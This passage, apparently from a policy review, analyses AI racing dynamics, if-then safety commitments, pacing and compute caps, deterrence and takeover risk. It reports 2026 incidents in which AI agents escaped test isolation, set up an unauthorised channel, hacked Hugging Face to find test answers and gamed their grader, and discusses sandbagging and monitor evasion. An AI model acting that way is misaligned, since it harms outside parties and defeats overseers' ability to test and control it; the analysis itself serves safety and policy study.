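| 3 | 67% | 75% | 0% | 32% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |

Knowledge adds danger because a team just behind the leader can see exactly how much safety work it must drop to get ahead, and the leader must then cut its own safety work to stay in front. A team without this knowledge would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain.

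In the last column, adding a third team raises the risk from 23 to 32 per cent, so a careful company that joins the race has to be considerably more careful than the others, or improve their conduct, to offset the risk it adds. The result about information is a weaker argument against openness than it seems, because the model leaves out agreements. Teams that had agreed to meet a safety standard would need to see inside each other's projects to check that the others were meeting it.

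### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a combined index of their capabilities, found in 2026 that the median stay in first place was about seven weeks, though some stays are much shorter. In November, Zvi's *AI #194* covered the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which he thought was the best choice for the hardest tasks. The next weekly issue, *AI #195*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it on Epoch's index.

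Seven weeks could understate a company's real lead, since it may have stronger models that it hasn't released. But seven weeks is only 7 to 13 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic has decided to put off its next main training run by at least six weeks, a delay that would use up most of the median time a company spends in the lead. Companies know their leads are short. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI amended its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

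Countries have longer leads than companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States is about six months ahead of China, which would allow half a year of safety work if American developers could pool the time. But while they compete with each other, the leading company can use only its lead over the next American company, however far behind the Chinese developers are. A national lead provides time for safety work only if the government makes its companies slow down together or merges their work into a single project like the one Aschenbrenner expects.

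### Is racing worth it even for the winner?

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a bad choice even for a country that would probably win and cares only about its own interests. They define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else, which includes avoiding anything that would slow the country's own work and trying to slow its competitors. They count Amodei as an advocate of racing because of his 2024 essay. Their objections apply fully to Aschenbrenner but only partly to Amodei, who since September 2026 has wanted his own side to slow down as well.

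Their first objection is that a country could solve alignment and still suffer a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They list five ways in which this might happen:

- A misaligned AGI takes power.
- The people who control an obedient AGI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of rapid disruptions weakens one social system after another until they collapse.
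- People gradually transfer power to obedient AI systems because competition gives them little choice.

If each of these risks had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. A complete solution to alignment would remove only the first, leaving about 19 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that some risks may rise as others fall, since evidence that AGI will be obedient could make misuse more likely. But solving alignment would not by itself persuade the loser of a race to accept defeat peacefully. That takes laws and political agreements, which are slow to make, and a race leaves little time for them.

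They give nuclear war particular attention. AI may make it easier to find missile submarines, which nuclear powers rely on to retaliate after a first strike. A state that fears losing its submarines has reason to keep its nuclear forces ready to launch at very short notice, even if its rival can't actually find them.

They also doubt that a race would produce a single winner. Advocates assume that the leader eventually gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. But if AI improves steadily, a slightly better system may give only a slight advantage. On an imaginary scale of capability, a leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Amodei's comparison of Marines with swordsmen involves a gap of three years, far longer than any lead on record.

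Rivals can also keep the gap small by training on a model's answers to copy its abilities, or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level is meant to withstand a determined, well-resourced state. If AI systems began to improve themselves very fast, a large gap could open before anyone stole the leader's model. But the leader would then also be more likely to lose control of its systems, and if it did, no country would dominate the others.

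Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to show how these points change the incentives. At first, a country scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The extra dangers lower the score for a mutual race to 1, and the doubts about a single winner lower the score for racing alone to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

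Strictly speaking that is right, but racing is still the better choice under the new scores. If its rival holds back, a country scores 3 whether it races or not, and if its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Restraint would be the better response to a rival that holds back if racing alone were even slightly dangerous to the racer, which seems likely. The case for restraint would also be stronger if a country could influence its rival's choice, and most of their argument for cooperation depends on this. A country that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, while one that holds back can offer an agreement with inspections and severe sanctions, as Cold War enemies sometimes did.

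They thought in 2025 that no real race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. They also cited a study that found no good evidence that China was racing to build AGI. That judgement may be out of date, since by June 2026 Amodei was calling AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Amodei is nearly certain, since he expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI whatever others do. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how China would respond to an offer not to race.

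### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using threats to prevent a race for AI dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disrupt the project. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Since every state could foresee this, none would make the attempt. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

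Critics ask what would trigger an attack, since AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that deterrence has always involved some ambiguity. They say that states should, in particular, not tolerate a rival's AI improving itself in a fast loop with hardly any human involvement. That threshold is also unclear. Calvin's list of complaints against Anthropic includes the company's own figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development work. Nobody knows what percentage would prompt a rival government to strike, and that government may not know either.

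Another criticism of deterrence is that it can't stop projects that rivals can't find. Defenders reply that a frontier project needs enormous data centres and many people, so spies have plenty to look for and many ways in. This reply is convincing for today's projects but will become less convincing as training takes less computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI for a while and then fail for that reason.

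They also worry about what happens before it fails. Governments will protect these projects better as the stakes rise, and AI systems may find and repair most of the software flaws that attackers would use. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, governments will have only missiles left to stop a rival's project. One that wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model might then fire on the building and start a nuclear crisis. Aschenbrenner's programme would make covert sabotage fail sooner, because securing American laboratories against Chinese spies, as he wants, would also keep out saboteurs.

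Deterrence works only if both governments believe that the other considers advanced AI either very dangerous or decisive. A leader who thinks advanced AI is just another technology won't expect an attack and won't be deterred. Sympathisers with the AI Futures Project's Plan A might add that a deal should prevent such attacks. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese account of the scenario, the project lists sabotage of data centres and conventional war among the likely results of an uncontrolled race.

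Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, which they say could buy time for safety research. They are unsure whether it carries a higher risk of nuclear war than a race does. They think it is most worth considering if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage appears imminent.

### What the leader does on arrival

Suppose the careful company or the democratic coalition builds superintelligence first. If it uses its lead for more safety work, its rivals will soon have superintelligence too. If it uses the system to stop them, it takes the kind of control over other countries that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to fight to prevent. It could also share control, but it would need institutions to share it with.

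Amodei favours sharing control of AI. In a CBS interview in September 2026, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said he would be willing to give up the technology to "the right combination of governments". He quickly qualified this, because he feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He had in mind oversight or joint governance by several elected governments rather than a simple transfer. He also said that this would take years, though on his own forecasts the technology might not take that long.

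Obsolete objects that nobody has asked people whether they want AGI at all, which is where a democratic process would begin. Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Voters seldom get to approve a technology in advance, so this complaint would apply to many inventions. It is stronger here because Amodei himself says that AI could kill millions of people.

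### The dispute over a handover

In November 2026 AI executives began to argue in public about whether people would remain in charge. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had set out the worry in *The Silent Consensus*, a Hyperdimensional essay based on a Harvard lecture and written in a personal capacity. He describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than any human competitor. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them. Once enough companies have done the same, people have lost control of the economy, even though no machine rebelled and each step made sense to the people who took it.

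Ball calls the belief that this is bound to happen, or that nobody can picture a workable alternative, the "silent consensus". He says it is not a secret plan and that many who hold it dislike the prospect. He rejects it. He thinks people have a claim to run the world because they built their civilisation, and that a citizen doesn't lose the right to choose his own path just because a neighbour has better judgement. But he admits that it is hard to explain how people would stay in control alongside far more intelligent machines.

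The race model helps explain why. Human review takes time, as safety work does, so a company under pressure from a hostile rival can spend only about as long on review as its lead allows. A developer could sincerely want people to make the decisions and still have only a few weeks for them to do so.

Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that many at Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). She relied on unnamed sources and an old company slide that described the ideal future as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She also cited Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and suggested in 2024 that AI systems might one day lead scientific research and give instructions to human researchers.

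Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that philosophers have claimed since antiquity that autocrats govern more efficiently than democracies, and that the case against autocracy applies "word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished government from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more automation could save many lives, though he wanted limits in some cases even there. He repeated Anthropic's view that it would not be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision.

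Most of the remarks that Mills quotes concern tasks and fit this distinction, but one fits it badly. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He offered this as one possibility, perhaps with rules derived from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The anonymous reports about Anthropic's staff could also be true of the staff but not of Amodei.

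Rivals had commercial reasons to press the charge, since Anthropic had held its initial public offering the week before. Sam Altman said that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang, now at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei accused such executives of repeating slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher lends some support to his accusation. Elon Musk has been blunter than any of them for more than a decade, predicting that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors".

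Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also disowned the silent consensus, according to Zvi's review of the quarrel. Zvi found Amodei's denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public, but wondered what democratic control would mean in practice. Zvi argues that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, but that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or would soon fall apart. Plan A also ends in a handover. According to ITmedia, its scenario gives AI systems control of infrastructure and armed forces after 2040, once researchers have shown that this is safe.

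Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks people can keep control of AI. In Zvi's summary of his proposal, developers would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others, keep the trustworthy systems ahead of any misaligned ones, and keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. In March, Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that more capable models were also better aligned, but that alignment was not improving fast enough for the higher stakes. But by Zvi's account, he now expects people to lose control quickly on the present course. His proposal would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

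## Can developers continue and still brake when danger appears?

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky proposed a compromise in which developers who can't agree on how fast to go might still agree on what would make them stop. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if companies built advanced AI soon and roughly as they were then doing. If everyone had shared his views, governments would have paused general improvements in AI, work on the best chips for training it, and research on better algorithms. He thought it might then be right to spend decades alternating between small steps and further pauses. But few people shared his views, and he was unsure about partial measures. He guessed that a US law against training anything stronger than the models of the day would do good, but that a patchily enforced executive order, which the next president might cancel, would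 do harm.

People who disagree about the danger can still accept a conditional promise. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities only in 2050 loses nothing today by promising to stop when they appear, and someone who trusts safety research to keep up expects the safeguards to be ready in time. Karnofsky hoped to build a coalition of such people, and he wanted it to be followed by laws stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves. He disclosed that he had a stake in the matter. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

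### How an if-then commitment works

A developer makes an if-then commitment in four steps. For biological weapons they might look like this:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, for example that a model could guide someone with basic training in biology through making a pathogen.
2. It tests new models for that capability, during training as well as before release.
3. It lists the safeguards such a model would need, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model.
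4. If the tests find the capability and the safeguards aren't ready, it stops. It may withhold the model from customers, stop training it, or both.

Developers have to test often enough to catch a model before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and quadruples in about six months. The three-month rule would normally apply first. The fourfold rule matters if progress becomes so fast that a model could change greatly within a few weeks.

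The threshold also has to be set below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, because users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. A developer that can't tell whether a model has reached that level should assume it has. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. It had the safeguards ready, so it never had to take the fourth step.

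### How the promises weakened

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2025, more than 16 companies had promised to follow safety plans of their own. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company foresaw an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

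OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. A revision in April 2025 added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce that it was relaxing the requirements, and check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

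Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Companies are most tempted to skip the fourth step when a rival is close behind, which is about when both changes allow them to skip it. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it takes effect only after a competitor has released something dangerous. Anthropic's exception could apply most of the time, since the median company stays in first place for only about seven weeks. Anthropic could defend its change as honest, because nobody gains from a promise that a company would break under pressure. But Karnofsky's compromise depended on that promise, and without it worried outsiders must rely on the company's judgement at the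 time.

### The brakes in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software, using isolated machines and weaker safeguards than in the versions its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the isolation, set up an improvised message board inside the company's network, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

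OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't know what that meant, and the tests resumed. The company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion.

The Preparedness Framework would not have prevented this even if everyone had followed it. It required safeguards before release for models that OpenAI rated "High" for a dangerous capability, but only models rated "Critical" needed them during development as well. The model behind most of the attack was for internal use, so the pre-release requirement did not apply to it. If-then commitments had mostly been written as if danger begins when customers get access.

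Both companies then stopped a good deal of work, though never all of it.

| When (2026) | What stopped | For how long | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra came out in early September |
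| August | Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Other training |
| September | OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| November | Main training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January | Sales of existing models, and safety research |

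In August OpenAI extended its precautions from release to training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. After deciding that its unreleased Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, OpenAI also required the strictest security for all work on the model. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems.

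These measures didn't prevent the next escape. In September an internal research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, announced they had found several more vulnerabilities, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

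OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a developer acting on a test result. The company had planned to release the model in October but cancelled after it did worse than its predecessor in safety tests. OpenAI lost little time as a result, since GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index by late November.

The year's record therefore partly supports Karnofsky. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars stopped valuable work without being legally required to, and used the time for repairs. But most of the stops followed an accident, whereas an if-then commitment should lead a company to stop because of a test result, before an accident happens. None of the completed pauses in frontier training lasted more than a few weeks, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough.

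### From stopping to pacing

In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic argued for a coordinated slowdown across the whole field to let "societal structures and alignment research" catch up. They wanted laboratories to be able to verify that their rivals had slowed, so that nobody could use the agreement to secretly get ahead, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The signatories wanted the ability to slow development but were not yet asking for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026)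 that "they don't want a pause". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the letter but said the need to slow down would arise "at some point in the future".

That point seems to have arrived within about six weeks. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns until laboratories shared safety standards. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company had just published figures showing that AI agents did three days' research work for every day its human researchers did. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same.

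Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He had been moved by the same acceleration and by the Hugging Face attack, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors in their offices on similar terms.
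2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Competition law makes some such agreements risky, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. Amodei attached conditions to the third step. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

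Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would not prevent an accident like the one in July, which involved a model the public never had.

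Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. The American and Chinese governments did not. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Later in September, Washington and Beijing set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged American companies to admit evaluators, but neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

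In January Amodei had called "substantially slowing" the technology untenable, so the September essay reversed his stated aim, but his conduct changed more slowly. Having evaluators present doesn't itself delay anything, and the two steps that would cause a delay depended on other people. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Anthropic, like its competitors, kept announcing ever more powerful models after the essay.

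In November, Anthropic postponed its next main training run. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, described this as a precaution rather than a response to any incident, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. That period may grow. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

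Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is longer than he seemed to think possible in January, but only a small part of the extra year or two he hopes pacing would provide.

### Can tests be trusted?

OpenAI's agents spent much of the July test reasoning about how the grader worked. Most had already got the right answer by cheating. But they had read a published description of the test and believed they also had to show that they had found the answer in the intended way, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's own grader never checked the method, and the attack did not improve their scores.

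A model that studies its grader to score well could use the same skill to score badly on purpose, if it had learned that a high score brings restrictions. The July agents were trying to pass, so their behaviour is evidence of the skill but not of a motive to underperform. The skill alone is still a problem for if-then commitments, because developers rely on tests to learn what a model can do when nobody is watching.

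More tests help only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three tests has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If the misses are unrelated, all three tests will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the time, or 0.8 per cent. If they miss it because the model detects that it is being tested and underperforms, all three may fail in the full 20 per cent of cases, and adding more tests of the same kind would not lower that figure.

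A company might also train a model to underperform so that it stays below a threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Auditors could briefly train the model on the relevant tasks, which tends to bring out a hidden ability, and use AI to search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

Developers can also read what a model writes to itself while working on a problem, which is how OpenAI reconstructed much of the July attack. But OpenAI concedes that its models have become harder to monitor as they have improved, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In November Pachocki proposed that all developers stay below a shared ceiling until they can monitor models better. For example, he said they should first have to show that they have a replacement for reading what models write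 to themselves.

Testing can also be dangerous. With some safeguards off, OpenAI tested how well a model could attack computers, and the test itself caused an accident. A developer that faithfully follows an if-then commitment will run more such tests on stronger models, so it needs strong containment before it knows whether a model is dangerous.

### Who sets the thresholds?

Under both companies' policies, the developer sets the danger threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough and can rewrite the rules. In his review of Amodei's November proposals, thezvi doubts that compulsory risk reports would do much to change this, because a company that wanted to game them could. He notes that Anthropic already has one document to satisfy California's AI law and another that it treats as its real policy. He still finds the voluntary reports valuable, since they often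 contain facts that embarrass the companies.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising remedy so far. Punto Informatico reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, on terms similar to employees'. At OpenAI, outsiders found security flaws that the company's own search had missed. But thezvi says that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. Even with full access, evaluators without the power to halt development would leave that decision to the company.

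A regulator with the power to stop a model could abuse that power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects the big laboratories to write rules that only they can afford to follow. That worry is weaker if the rules cover only frontier models, which newcomers can seldom afford to train anyway.

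### Rivals and money

A careful company may lose ground each time it pauses, and may end up with less influence over the models that matter most. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its own next model. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

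Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way around this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, and the others hear about it and pause related work too. They study the danger together and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure might be enough to make companies do this. They could also sign an agreement or hire a single auditor to test all their models, or a law could require them to take part. If such an arrangement had existed in July, Anthropic and Google would have stopped comparable experiments while OpenAI investigated, and neither would have gained an advantage from the delay. However, competitors who agree to hold back products may be forming an illegal cartel.

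Agreement has been hard to reach even among developers who say they want it. In October, Altman went through three proposals the industry had discussed with his employees, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* judged that OpenAI would find it harder than it expected to get everyone to accept one.

An agreement among American companies would not bind China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It proposes that the United States slow down for part of that year and speed up again if China came close. It also argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might hand the results to China. If the companies improved their security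 during a slowdown, they might have a larger lead at the stage when it matters.

Money makes any slowdown harder and gives reason to doubt those who call for one. Roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worry may be genuine, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would benefit whichever company was ahead. Karpf concludes that governments should set the pace rather than let the industry police itself.

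One way to judge a company's motive is to compare what it asks of everyone with what it does alone. A law requiring a 90-day wait might well protect a leader. But a leader that postpones its own next model by six weeks gives competitors a chance to overtake it, and Anthropic announced such a postponement less than two weeks after its shares began trading. However, the wait it imposed on itself is 14 days, not 90. One would expect this difference from a company that is sincere but unwilling to fall far behind, and it is also an argument for a law, which would bind its competitors too.

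### Checkpoints, waiting periods and caps

A checkpoint doesn't delay development while models are harmless, and it lets anyone who solves the safety problem progress quickly. But it depends entirely on the tests and on whoever judges the results. The alternatives slow everyone by a fixed rule, whether or not anyone has detected a danger.

Amodei's waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, and he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company needs 24 weeks to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after. Suppose also that work on each model begins only when the previous one is allowed to help. The waiting period then has these effects:

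| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Time for the first five models | Time for the next five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 14 days | 54.5 weeks | 11.5 weeks |
| 90 days | 98 weeks | 66 weeks |
| Nine months | 202.5 weeks | 196.5 weeks |

Without a wait, the second five models arrive in ten days, too fast for anyone to study them. A fourteen-day wait hardly matters at first but stretches those ten days to almost three months. The halving is an invented assumption, and the table exaggerates the delay, since people and older models would keep working during the wait. But because the wait matters little unless development speeds up, someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development would give up little by accepting the rule, much as Karnofsky's sceptics could accept a conditional pause.

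The AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month wait, so companies could use only models at least that old for AI research. This would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own wait, and a company under pressure could describe a lot of ordinary development as safety work.

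A cap on compute avoids some of these judgements. Under one version, companies would have to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The publication rule is meant to remove the temptation to cheat, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay for the research and then give the benefits to its competitors. The AI Futures Project still assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing power would.

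Auditors can measure shares of compute, and a government can't easily use a rule based on them to punish one company it dislikes. But a constant share adds most of the extra time early, while models are still comparatively weak. The time would be more useful later, when a mistake could be fatal and AI could do more of the safety research.

Pachocki's ceiling would limit capability directly. He suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and GPT-4 among 2.5. Pachocki expects new capabilities, though he doesn't know which, at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or about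 two continuations. A score like this is harder to dispute than a judgment about whether a model is dangerous. But companies use different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and later training can make a model much more capable without changing the score it had after initial training.

The most ambitious proposal is to cap the risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period, and the government would forbid anything above a limit. The AI Futures Project offers 1 per cent a month as an example. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the combined chance of a takeover would be about 40 per cent. In the project's example, the United States could not get the risk any lower on its own while staying ahead of China, and at full speed the risk would be 75 per cent. The project admits that this is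 an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Unlike rules about compute or waiting, a risk cap would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But it would rely most on human judgement, and assessors would have to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, under pressure from the companies they assess. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with the cruder rules and move towards risk limits as assessors gained experience. For an immediate trial, it favours reserving 5 to 20 per cent of compute for published safety research, because companies and auditors will need practice in deciding what they can safely publish.

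## Can society be made to withstand AI that is not stopped?

Restraints at OpenAI or Anthropic protect people from a dangerous capability only until somebody without such restraints has it too. That may not take long, because several developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. People who expect dangerous capabilities to spread like this, whatever the leading companies do, want governments and companies to build defences before that happens.

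### Locking models up, or preparing for their release

Besides deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding models against theft and building in safeguards. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that an AI-assisted attack could kill millions but doubts that this plan would work for more than a couple of years. A rule about the frontier only ever has to cover the few largest training runs, but a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more people every year because the ability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

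The price of an AI capability can fall quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six.

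Toner instead proposes building defences during the adaptation buffer, when defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do. She thinks developers could lengthen this period by delaying open releases, and researchers could lengthen it by forecasting capabilities before any model has them. She therefore supports some of the same restrictions as Hendrycks and his co-authors, but only to gain time.

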